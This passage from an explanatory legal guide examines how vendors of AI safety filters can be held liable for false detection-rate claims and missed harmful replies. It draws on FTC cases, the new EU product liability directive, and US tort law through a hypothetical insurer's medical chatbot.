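The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, an Evolv scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. A guardrail vendor could face a similar allegation if it advertised the detection rate from a strict setting alongside the false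 positive rate from a lenient one.

The FTC's second charge concerned a test report by a sports security centre, which Evolv advertised as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party" (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). According to the FTC, Evolv had helped to design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. A vendor that commissions a test should therefore disclose its part in it.

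The remedy covered only some customers. Under the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), schools that had bought scanners between April 2022 and June 2023 got 60 days to cancel. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after they started using the first ones. The FTC probably assumed that these schools knew what they were buying. By that reasoning, the insurer could lose a similar right to cancel because it ran its own acceptance test, which is another reason to put that right in the contract. NBC Chicago reported that one district, in Utica, New York, cancelled its Evolv contract without the FTC's help.

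Evolv said the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the core effectiveness of its scanners, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The order does allow the company to sell the same scanner with more careful advertising.

The commissioners disagreed even about the right to cancel. The FTC had sued directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of its Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 allows orders about future conduct but not refunds. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that letting schools stop paying rewrote their contracts and amounted to a refund. Ferguson accepted the remedy because it only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments, but placed it "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. The agency can seek refunds under another section, but it must usually first win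 a final order in its own proceedings, then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

accessiBe sold software that it said could make any website meet an international accessibility standard. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, quotes a video offering "every business" compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year. The FTC alleged that the software failed on basic parts of websites, such as menus, headings and tables. The company also paid for articles that looked like impartial reviews.

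accessiBe apparently had evidence against its own claim. Silktide's *FTC proposes $1 million fine against accessiBe over misleading AI accessibility claims* quotes a passage of the complaint saying that accessiBe's testers had found errors on nearly all the websites they checked. A guardrail vendor that kept advertising 99% after its own tests had shown 90% would be in similar trouble.

The FTC may use accessiBe's $1 million to compensate customers, but each would get very little. The company claimed on its home page that 167,743 businesses trusted it. If they shared the money equally, each would receive about $6, compared with $490 a year for the standard plan. The order provides for redress to purchasers and subscribers, but not to people with disabilities who couldn't use their websites.

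The FTC's order also requires accessiBe to tell customers, before they commit to paying, that the software won't fix pages on other domains unless those domains use it too. That condition is an assumption of use, though the FTC doesn't use that term. A similar order could require a guardrail vendor to disclose that its detection rate applies only to English text.

Pieces Technologies sold software that summarizes patients' records. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. The Texas attorney general found this figure "likely inaccurate". Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 independent summaries to support such a rate with 95% confidence, even if none contained a severe error. A hospital could have asked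 Pieces how many summaries it had checked and who had decided which errors were severe.

Texas relied on its own consumer protection law even though the claims were addressed to hospitals, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its error rate accurately. Because the case settled, nobody outside the investigation can tell from it what the true error rate was.

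### When the customer is a business

Section 5's ban on deceptive practices doesn't mention consumers, so it may protect the insurer even though the insurer is a large company. In 2008 a federal court in Illinois rejected a finance company's argument that the small businesses and religious organizations it dealt with fell outside the FTC's protection.

The FTC has continued to take this broad view. It described accessiBe's customers as consumers, although they were buying software for business websites. In the announcement of that case, an FTC official said companies "must be able to trust that products do what they are advertised to do". Ferguson also called the schools that bought Evolv's scanners "consumers".

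No court has tested these recent cases, and none of them involved a buyer with much ability to check the product. The FTC may be less eager to help a large insurer that has lawyers and its own test results. The FTC's 1983 statement still offers the insurer some support. The agency is most reluctant to act over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because their sellers depend on repeat customers. A guardrail is hard to judge, and a buyer may not notice its misses for months.

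The FTC could also point to people who depend on the product without having chosen it. Holyoak argued that the Evolv case protected schoolchildren as well as their schools. The insurer's members are in the same position as those children.

### Suits by rivals, states and whistleblowers

A competing vendor may have a stronger motive than the FTC to challenge a false 99% claim. The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law, also lets a company sue over false advertising that is likely to hurt its sales or reputation. A court can stop the advertisement and award damages or the advertiser's profits. The insurer can't sue under the Act. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that even a business misled by a supplier into buying an inferior product isn't protected.

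A rival generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can win by showing that the advertiser lacks evidence for it. An advertisement that cites tests is easier for a rival to attack, because the rival can win by showing that those tests don't support the claim. Vendors can also be sued for unfavourable statements about competitors. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed a security company to sue a rival for calling the company's programs "malicious" and a "threat", holding that these were statements of fact. But if every vendor in a market advertises equally weak figures, none of them has much reason to sue first.

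Some state laws let the insurer sue directly. Massachusetts allows one business to sue another for deceptive conduct, and courts can double or triple the damages if the conduct was knowing or wilful. Texas also lets businesses sue, but not those with assets of $25 million or more, which would rule out most health insurers. A vendor's contract usually specifies which state's law applies, so the insurer should have its lawyers check this before signing.

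Sales to the US government are riskier for a vendor. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly or recklessly uses a false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle allegations that it had sold government agencies video surveillance software with security flaws it knew about. An engineer who knew that a guardrail's 99% figure was invented could bring a similar case. The case would be weaker if the agency had learned the true rate and kept paying, since this suggests that the figure didn't matter to the agency.

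### Business advertising in the EU and the UK

The EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. A 2006 directive covers misleading advertising to businesses. It lets national courts or authorities require an advertiser to prove a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. This resembles the American substantiation rule, but each member state decides who can bring a case and what penalties apply.

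The 2006 directive also covers comparisons with competitors. An advertiser may compare products if the comparison is objective and uses features that others can verify. A vendor that ranks its guardrail first without publishing the test items or settings would struggle to meet that condition.

In the UK, misleading advertising to businesses can be a criminal offence under regulations from 2008. The regulations give buyers no right to damages, so a British insurer would have to rely on its contract or the law of misrepresentation.

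A complaint to the UK's Advertising Standards Authority is cheaper. The advertising code it applies counts anyone likely to see an advertisement as a consumer, including people at work, and covers companies' own websites. Advertisers must hold documentary evidence for factual claims before they publish them. The authority can't impose fines or award compensation, but it can tell a vendor to withdraw a claim. It also publishes its rulings, so other buyers could learn that the vendor had failed to support its 99% claim.

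### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has become more cautious about some AI cases. On December 22, 2025, it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, over a feature that wrote testimonials and reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the agency justified this by saying that the alleged facts did not violate Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The FTC had only two of its five possible members at the time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

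This decision doesn't help a vendor that invents a detection rate. The complaint against Rytr concerned what customers might do with its tool, whereas Workado had allegedly misdescribed its own product. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes the FTC's statement that it will still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do. The agency had also finalized the Workado order a month after the Action Plan appeared. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product *unfair*, which is a separate charge from deception.

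On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The statement could create a problem for companies that use filters. According to Techdirt's critical opinion piece *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the FTC's theory is that users expect the most accurate answer an AI can give, so a developer that steers answers toward other goals without saying so probably deceives them. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the warning extends to companies that alter outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states.

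It is unclear whether the FTC's proposed policy statement would cover an output filter. A filter that secretly rewrites an answer fits the proposal's theory better than one that openly blocks it. The insurer could also argue that blocking dangerous medication advice makes its chatbot more accurate. Techdirt objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and conflicts with Supreme Court decisions on free speech. A final policy statement would describe how the FTC intends to enforce the law, but it wouldn't bind the courts.

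The insurer can reduce its risk in the meantime by telling members that a safety filter checks the chatbot's answers and may block some of them. Techdirt reports that developers could avoid liability under the proposal by making clear disclosures.

Other recent actions concern AI model developers, not vendors of separate guardrails. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). In October, eight state attorneys general brought suits over safety claims about ChatGPT. If one of these suits reaches judgment, the court may have to decide how much evidence a company needs before it calls an AI product safe, which would give guardrail vendors a better idea of the evidence their own claims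 require.

### How much a complaint can achieve

Deception cases can end quickly once a company agrees to settle. A judge signed the Evolv order nine days after the FTC filed the case, and no school had to prove it had lost money. But the FTC didn't file until about two years after the scanner missed the knife, and Workado had stopped making its 98% claim about ten months before the FTC announced a settlement. An insurer with a faulty filter can't wait that long, so it has to rely on its contract.

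The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement, so the first penalty is often too small to deter a false claim. Workado paid nothing, though breaking the resulting order could cost it up to $53,088 per violation. A vendor might decide that an impressive but untested figure is worth the risk, especially since the FTC has brought few cases over AI accuracy claims.

The law also does little about risks that a vendor never mentions. Microsoft, for example, publishes no detection rate for its filter, so the FTC would have no figure to challenge. The agency treats the sale of a product as an implied promise that it is fit for its purpose, which might cover a filter that caught almost nothing. But Section 5 sets no minimum detection rate, so a vendor can lawfully sell a filter that catches 80% of dangerous replies if it doesn't mislead anyone about the filter.

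Stricter enforcement could lead vendors to publish fewer figures, because a vendor that advertises no error rate needs no evidence for one. Buyers can counter this by refusing to consider a filter until its vendor supplies an error rate.

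## Claiming compensation when a guardrail fails

An FTC order can change a vendor's advertising, but it won't pay a patient's hospital bill. Suppose the filter let through the chatbot's advice to halve the father's heart medicine, his daughter followed it, and he was hospitalized and missed two months of work. He has no contract with the insurer or the vendor.

He can still sue both. In a *negligence* claim, he has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, which many countries apply to products, he has to show that a product was defective and injured him, even if its maker was careful. Strict liability would suit him better, because he knows nothing about how either company tested the filter, but it applies only if the law treats software as a product.

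### Where the new EU rules apply

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies first supply on or after December 9, 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither directive, so the EU corrected it in May.

The old rules still govern a filter released before the new directive applies, but a major update can count as a new release if it changes the product's performance and increases the risk in a way the vendor had not foreseen. A vendor that replaces the model inside a 2025 filter next spring might therefore bring the filter under the directive.

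Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky's guide for small software companies, *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria had only a ministry's draft as of December 4.

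If his country misses the deadline, the father generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. The courts would have to read existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, but under the older laws it is often unclear whether software is a product. He might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

### Whom the father can sue

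Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, so the vendor is the filter's manufacturer. The insurer is probably the chatbot's manufacturer, because the term includes a company that has a product made for it or puts its own name on one, even if the product is free. The insurer could argue that the chatbot is just part of its insurance service, since the directive doesn't cover services as such.

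The filter is also a *component* of the chatbot. If a defect in the filter made the chatbot defective, the father can claim the full amount from either company, though he can't collect it twice. If the vendor is outside the EU, he can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

Both companies would probably argue that information caused the father's injury, not a product. The recitals (explanatory notes) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) exclude information and the content of digital files, such as e-books, from product liability. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view of the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the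 newspaper a defective product.

A chatbot's advice to halve a dose looks much like that newspaper column. The father could answer that he is complaining about the software that composed the advice and the software that failed to stop it. This argument is stronger against the vendor, because its filter gives no advice and only has to recognize dangerous advice. No court can have applied the new directive to this question yet.

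The directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the insurer had used a classifier that a university group gave away for research, the group would owe the father nothing, but the insurer would be liable for the classifier's defects because the classifier was part of its chatbot. It is less clear whether the exemption covers free classifiers from Meta, Google or OpenAI, because they come from businesses. Januschewsky, who develops software himself, suspects that the business context matters more than whether the software is free. Some free models also come with restrictions on use, so they may not fit the directive's description of open-source software.

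### Is a filter defective whenever it misses?

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts must ask what the public at large may expect, not what the father expected. They consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, its foreseeable use, and its ability to keep learning. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and the description also fits a filter meant to block dangerous medication advice.

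Suppose the filter misses 5% of dangerous replies, its vendor publishes this figure, and the daughter received one of the missed replies. The father would argue that a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has failed, even if it has detected many others. He never agreed to a 5% miss rate, and he couldn't have protected himself against it. The companies chose to accept the risk and earn money from the chatbot, so they should pay when the chatbot injures someone.

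The vendor would argue that failure to prevent damage is only one of several circumstances. People can't reasonably expect perfection from a filter that has to judge meaning, since no known method catches every dangerous reply without blocking harmless ones. A stricter filter can also hurt people, for example by blocking a reply that tells someone to call an ambulance.

Two English cases under the 1985 directive suggest arguments for each side. In 2000 a judge rejected a claim over a broken condom, partly because people know that condoms sometimes fail and the maker had never claimed otherwise. A year later, another judge ruled for patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus and couldn't tell which, but nobody had told the public, who expected clean blood. The father is more like the transfusion patients. A notice on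 the chatbot would give the companies only limited help, because under the new directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

More recent English decisions, on hip implants, favour the vendor. In 2018 a court held that a natural tendency to fail is not in itself a defect, and it compared the implant's failure rate with those of other implants. The EU's Court of Justice also considered group failure rates in a 2015 case on pacemakers, and allowed courts to treat every device in a series as defective if the series had an abnormally high risk of failure, even without proof that the claimant's own device was faulty.

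A court that followed this approach would ask whether the filter's miss rate was abnormally high, rather than treat each miss as a defect. A 5% miss rate might be acceptable if good filters do no better on medical advice, but probably not if the vendor had advertised 1%. Customers with the same version run the same software, so proof that it misses far too much could also help people suing other buyers. The vendor would point out that detection rates vary with settings and traffic, which is much less true of pacemakers.

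Vendors would resist liability for every miss partly because the claims could exceed their fee. At 1,000 dangerous replies a month, a filter that misses 5% lets through 600 a year. If one in 200 of those injures someone and the average claim is €50,000, claims come to €150,000 a year, more than the €120,000 a year that the insurer would pay for a whole package of filters. Without a filter, the same assumptions give 60 injuries and €3 million in claims a year. For an insurer that has to pay for injuries itself, the package would therefore be worth buying even if the vendor raised its price by the full €150,000.

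The father has an easier case against the insurer. He can argue that a chatbot is unsafe if it tells people to halve a heart medicine, even if its filter performs as well as any other. So if a court ruled that the filter was not defective, the insurer would have to pay alone.

### Would the father have been hurt anyway?

The father also has to link the defect to his illness. To succeed against the vendor, he must show that a filter of acceptable quality would have flagged this reply, that the insurer's software would then have blocked it, that his daughter would have kept to the prescribed dose if she hadn't seen it, and that the lower dose made him ill. The claim could fail at any of these steps. For example, the insurer may have left the filter in logging mode, or the daughter may have already decided to halve the dose and asked the chatbot only for reassurance.

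Probability makes it hard to show that a better filter would have flagged the reply. Suppose a court decides that an acceptable filter may miss 2% of dangerous replies. Let *a* be this acceptable miss rate and *m* the actual one. If the acceptable filter would miss only replies that the actual filter also misses, then the chance that it would have caught the father's reply is:

1 − *a* ÷ *m*

| Actual miss rate | Misses in 1,000 dangerous replies | Misses an acceptable filter would have caught | Chance for the father's reply |
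|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 20% | 200 | 180 | 90% |

English and American courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. By that standard, the father would lose against a filter that misses 3% and win against one that misses 5%, even though both miss more than they should. Many courts in continental Europe require more certainty, so even a 60% probability might not be enough.

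The calculation depends heavily on whether the two filters miss the same replies. If their errors were independent, the acceptable filter would have had a 98% chance of catching the father's reply, whatever the actual filter's miss rate. Real filters' errors probably overlap in part, since some replies are hard for all filters and others for only one.

If the insurer stored the conversation and can still run last month's version of the filter, it can get a better answer by testing whether that version blocks the reply. If it does, and the insurer's settings and software haven't changed, the update is almost certainly why the reply got through. This is another reason to require the vendor to keep earlier versions available after an update.

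Under the directive, once the father has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order either company to disclose relevant documents and to compile new ones from its data. The vendor might have to produce its test results and update history, and the insurer the document in which a senior manager accepted 20 missed replies a month. Courts must limit these orders to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries a company can't withhold its in-house lawyers' messages as privileged, so the insurer should assume that a court may read them.

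The directive also lets courts presume what the father can't prove:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctioned in normal use |
| The defect caused the injury | The product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect |
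| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and the father shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

A filter that crashed and let everything through might count as an obvious malfunction, but one wrong decision among thousands probably wouldn't. If the father can show that the filter was bad at catching medication advice, his illness is the typical result of that defect. The companies then have to prove that a good filter would also have missed the reply, using the calculation above or, better, a test on an older version.

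The father doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this presumption, though it is unclear whether the directive allows that.

A claimant who can't establish a defect can still sue for negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims against AI companies easier to prove but later withdrew it, and EU lawmakers now disagree about whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

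### The vendor's defences and the insurer's share

The vendor of a defective component isn't liable if it proves that the chatbot's defect came from the insurer's design or instructions. For example, the vendor could show that the insurer sent the filter only the latest reply, although the documentation required the whole conversation. The vendor's best evidence would be written assumptions of use. The insurer should therefore keep proof that it met those assumptions, and a record of any settings the vendor's engineers recommended.

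A maker can usually avoid liability if the defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence doesn't cover software that is still under the maker's control, which includes any product the maker can update. A vendor that breaks its filter with a June update is liable even if the January version worked well. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, which could matter when a new kind of attack becomes widely known and the vendor does nothing.

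Under the directive, a manufacturer is also not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge of the time. This defence might cover a completely new attack, but not an error rate that the vendor has measured. In the hepatitis case, the English judge rejected a similar defence because doctors knew that some blood was infected, even though they couldn't identify which. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence altogether and Germany will keep it for most products.

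A court can reduce the father's compensation if his own carelessness contributed to the injury. His daughter's carelessness normally doesn't count against him, because he isn't legally responsible for what an adult daughter does. If the daughter had halved her own dose, the companies could argue that she should have called a pharmacist first. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. The father has three years to sue, starting when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. He normally can't sue more than ten years after the product's release.

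If the insurer pays the father in full, it can try to recover some or all of the money from the vendor under national law, though a contractual liability cap may limit how much it gets. Under the directive's special rule for small software makers, the insurer can validly waive this right in advance if the vendor was a small company when it released the filter. EU law defines a small company as one with fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million, counting linked companies. Many guardrail start-ups are that small, so the insurer should check the contract for such a waiver before signing.

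### Losses the directive doesn't cover

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. The directive doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for work.

The directive also excludes *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss that doesn't result from personal injury or property damage. If the chatbot wrongly told a member that her plan covered an operation and she had to pay for it herself, she would have no claim under the directive. Discrimination and privacy breaches don't trigger liability either, though other laws may cover them. The insurer's requirement to keep one member's data from another therefore depends on data protection law and the vendor's contract.

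The insurer can't use the directive to recover its own business losses. In the earlier example of a €3 million loss, it might recover part of the €1.9 million it paid to injured people, because the vendor was also liable to them. The €400,000 in legal and investigation costs and the €700,000 from lost customers fall outside the directive.

If a health insurer paid for a member's treatment, national law or its policy may transfer her claim for those costs to the insurer, and the directive allows the insurer to pursue it. The insurer that runs the chatbot would then be suing the vendor over an injury for which the insurer may itself be liable. The father's own health insurer wouldn't have this problem and could pursue both companies for his hospital bill.

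### Is software a product in the United States?

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's influential summary of the law defines a product as a tangible item, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar way.

American courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. But the court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too.

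The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the company argued strict liability couldn't apply because the chatbot was software, not a tangible good. The judge allowed the case to proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product* notes that the ruling treats the app as a product only where the alleged defect lies in its design, not in the ideas or expression it contains.

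That distinction would help the father if he based his claim on the filter. Advice to halve a dose is expression, so a claim about the words alone could fail, as the claim in the mushroom case did. Releasing a chatbot with a weak filter for blocking medical advice looks more like a matter of design.

Many states also require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A stricter threshold is an obvious candidate. In the earlier example of a filter with three settings, moving from medium to strict would have cut misses from 30 to 10 a month but added about 15,000 wrong refusals. The companies would argue that the extra refusals made the strict setting unreasonable.

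### When the supplier of a part is liable

Google did not make the Character.AI app, so Garcia relied on the *component parts doctrine*. Under this doctrine, a supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the injury. If the part was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and this defect caused the injury.

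The judge found that Garcia had alleged enough against Google on this theory. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and provided computing power without which the app couldn't have existed. The app's use of technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough by itself to make Google a supplier. The judge contrasted Google's alleged role with an earlier case, in which a company's ordinary collaboration with a car maker on the design of car seats was not enough to show substantial participation.

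A guardrail vendor would therefore be liable for a defective filter even if the insurer did all the integration. If the filter worked properly but the insurer gave it only half the conversation, the vendor would probably not be liable, unless its engineers had helped design that setup. A vendor that offers to tune its filter for each customer takes on more legal risk than one that supplies only the software and a manual.

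*Garcia* is a weak precedent because the judge had to treat Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, and a ruling by one federal trial court doesn't bind other courts. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary by law professor Goldman, suggests that the novelty of generative AI confused the judge. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes more positively that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

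Later cases have also focused on the companies that offer chatbots. Stan reports that courts have refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230's protection for platforms. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints from October, eight by states and five by private plaintiffs, most of them against OpenAI.

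No court appears to have decided whether a company that sells only a guardrail is liable to a person injured by a reply the guardrail missed. The nearest comparison is Google's position in *Garcia*, but Google allegedly supplied the technology that produced the harmful conversations, whereas a guardrail vendor supplies a product meant to stop them.

Guardrail vendors may also have their own defence under a less familiar part of Section 230, which protects companies that give others the technical means to restrict objectionable material. Courts have applied it to security software that blocked another company's programs. It fits a complaint about wrongly blocked content much better than one about a harmful reply that the guardrail missed. A vendor could still argue that it covers any claim arising from the sale of a filter, and courts would have to decide whether dangerous medical advice is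 the kind of material the law was meant to cover.

### Why the insurer can't usually sue in tort

The American *economic loss rule* generally prevents a business from using product liability or negligence law to recover purely financial losses from a defective product. In a 1986 case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, the Supreme Court reasoned that businesses can negotiate warranties and decide who bears such losses, so it left those losses to contract law. The insurer therefore can't avoid a low liability cap by suing for its lost customers under product liability law.

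| Loss | EU directive | US product liability and negligence law |
|---|---|---|
| The father's medical costs and lost pay | Covered | Covered |
| The father's pain and suffering | Covered if national law allows | Usually covered |
| The insurer's investigation costs | Not covered | Usually not covered |
| The insurer's lost customers | Not covered | Usually not covered |
| A member's bill after wrong advice about coverage | Not covered | Usually not covered |

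The rule has exceptions, such as for some kinds of fraud, and its scope varies by state. Florida's highest court has limited it to product liability cases since 2013. In such a state, the insurer might want the court to treat the filter as a service, while the father would want it treated as a product.

### Negligence by a company that promised protection

If an American court decides that the filter is a service, the father can still sue the vendor for negligence. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an older summary that many state courts follow, deals with this situation in section 324A. It applies to a company that agrees to provide a service to someone else and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If the company is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, it is liable in any of three situations:

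- its carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- it took over a duty that its customer owed to the third party;
- the harm occurred because the customer or the third party relied on the service.

On the first ground, the vendor would argue that its filter never increased the risk, because without it every dangerous reply would have reached members. That is a good answer unless an update disrupted some other protection. On the second ground, the father would have to show that the insurer owed him a duty of care over the chatbot's advice and had handed at least part of that duty to the vendor. Some courts require the vendor to have taken over the whole duty, which would be hard to prove if the insurer still chose the settings and reviewed flagged replies.

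The father's best argument is probably reliance. Suppose the insurer had a simple rule that replaced any reply about doses with the nurse line's number, and switched that rule off after buying the filter. The old rule would have stopped the advice about the heart medicine, so the father was worse off because the insurer trusted the vendor. The father had never heard of the filter, but the insurer's reliance is enough.

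New York's highest court applies a similar but narrower test. In 1994 it allowed a nurse to recover from a company that had taken over a hospital's entire maintenance programme, after a wall fan fell on her. In 2002 it rejected a woman's claim against a snow-clearing contractor after she slipped on ice, because the property owner had retained its duty to keep the site safe. A vendor that runs the whole safety system, including the decision to block, looks more like the maintenance company than the snow contractor, while the reverse is true of a vendor that only returns a score and leaves the blocking to the insurer.

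### Does a well-rated filter show that the insurer took care?

How carefully the insurer chose its filter could decide a negligence case, though it doesn't matter under strict liability. The insurer would argue that it isn't an AI company, that it bought a product an outside laboratory had scored highly, and that other insurers do the same. Courts treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care.

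Courts don't treat following common industry practice as proof of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The father could make the same argument about insurers that rely on a laboratory's score without checking whether the test included any medical advice.

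The judge who wrote that opinion, Learned Hand, later suggested a formula for reasonable care. A company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size:

cost of the precaution < probability × loss

The insurer's acceptance test would take about 400 hours of nurses' time, or $20,000 at $50 an hour. Suppose it would have led the insurer to choose a filter that misses 20 dangerous replies a month instead of 50, which is 360 fewer misses a year. If one miss in 200 causes an injury that costs $50,000, the better filter would prevent about $90,000 of harm in its first year. On these figures, skipping the test would be careless, even if the filter the insurer chose without it had an excellent rating.

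The insurer's records could also hurt its case. The father's lawyer could show a jury the document in which a manager accepted 20 missed replies a month and present it as a decision to let patients come to harm. The insurer would answer that every filter misses some replies and that it chose its limit after weighing the danger against thousands of wrong refusals. If it had never written down a limit, the lawyer would have no such document to show, but the insurer would have no evidence that it had considered the danger.

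A buyer also has to keep monitoring its chatbot after the purchase. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The award was only a few hundred Canadian dollars and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but an insurer that ignored months of rising guardrail misses would have a weaker excuse than Air Canada had.

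### British law under review

The UK left the EU before the new directive, so England, Wales and Scotland still use the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 directive into British law. The Act covers goods and electricity, but it is unclear whether it covers software that a customer downloads or uses online. In the St Albans case over faulty tax software, one judge remarked that a disk containing a program counts as goods but the program itself does not. The remark concerned sales law and didn't decide the case, but a vendor could cite it.

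The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Consumer Protection Act 1987 in 2025. It is considering whether the Act suits digital products and AI. The Commission can only recommend changes, so Parliament would have to pass them.

According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must implement the new EU directive by December 9, 2026, even though it is outside the EU. Once it does, a father in Belfast could use the EU's rules on disclosure and presumptions against the filter's vendor, while a father in Liverpool might have to prove negligence.

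## Relying on a certificate, an audit or an insurance policy

A father who has to prove negligence in a Liverpool court may wait years for compensation. The health insurer would rather prevent the injury, so it may prefer a vendor that outsiders have already checked, and it may want insurance against whatever they missed. Suppose two vendors on its shortlist attach certificates to their answers, neither of which includes a detection rate. One certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the other is for AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents.

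### How to read a certificate

A buyer should first check what the outside body certified, which may be a product, a single AI agent, or only a *management system* (the policies and routines by which a company runs its work). A vendor can put a similar badge on its website in all three cases.

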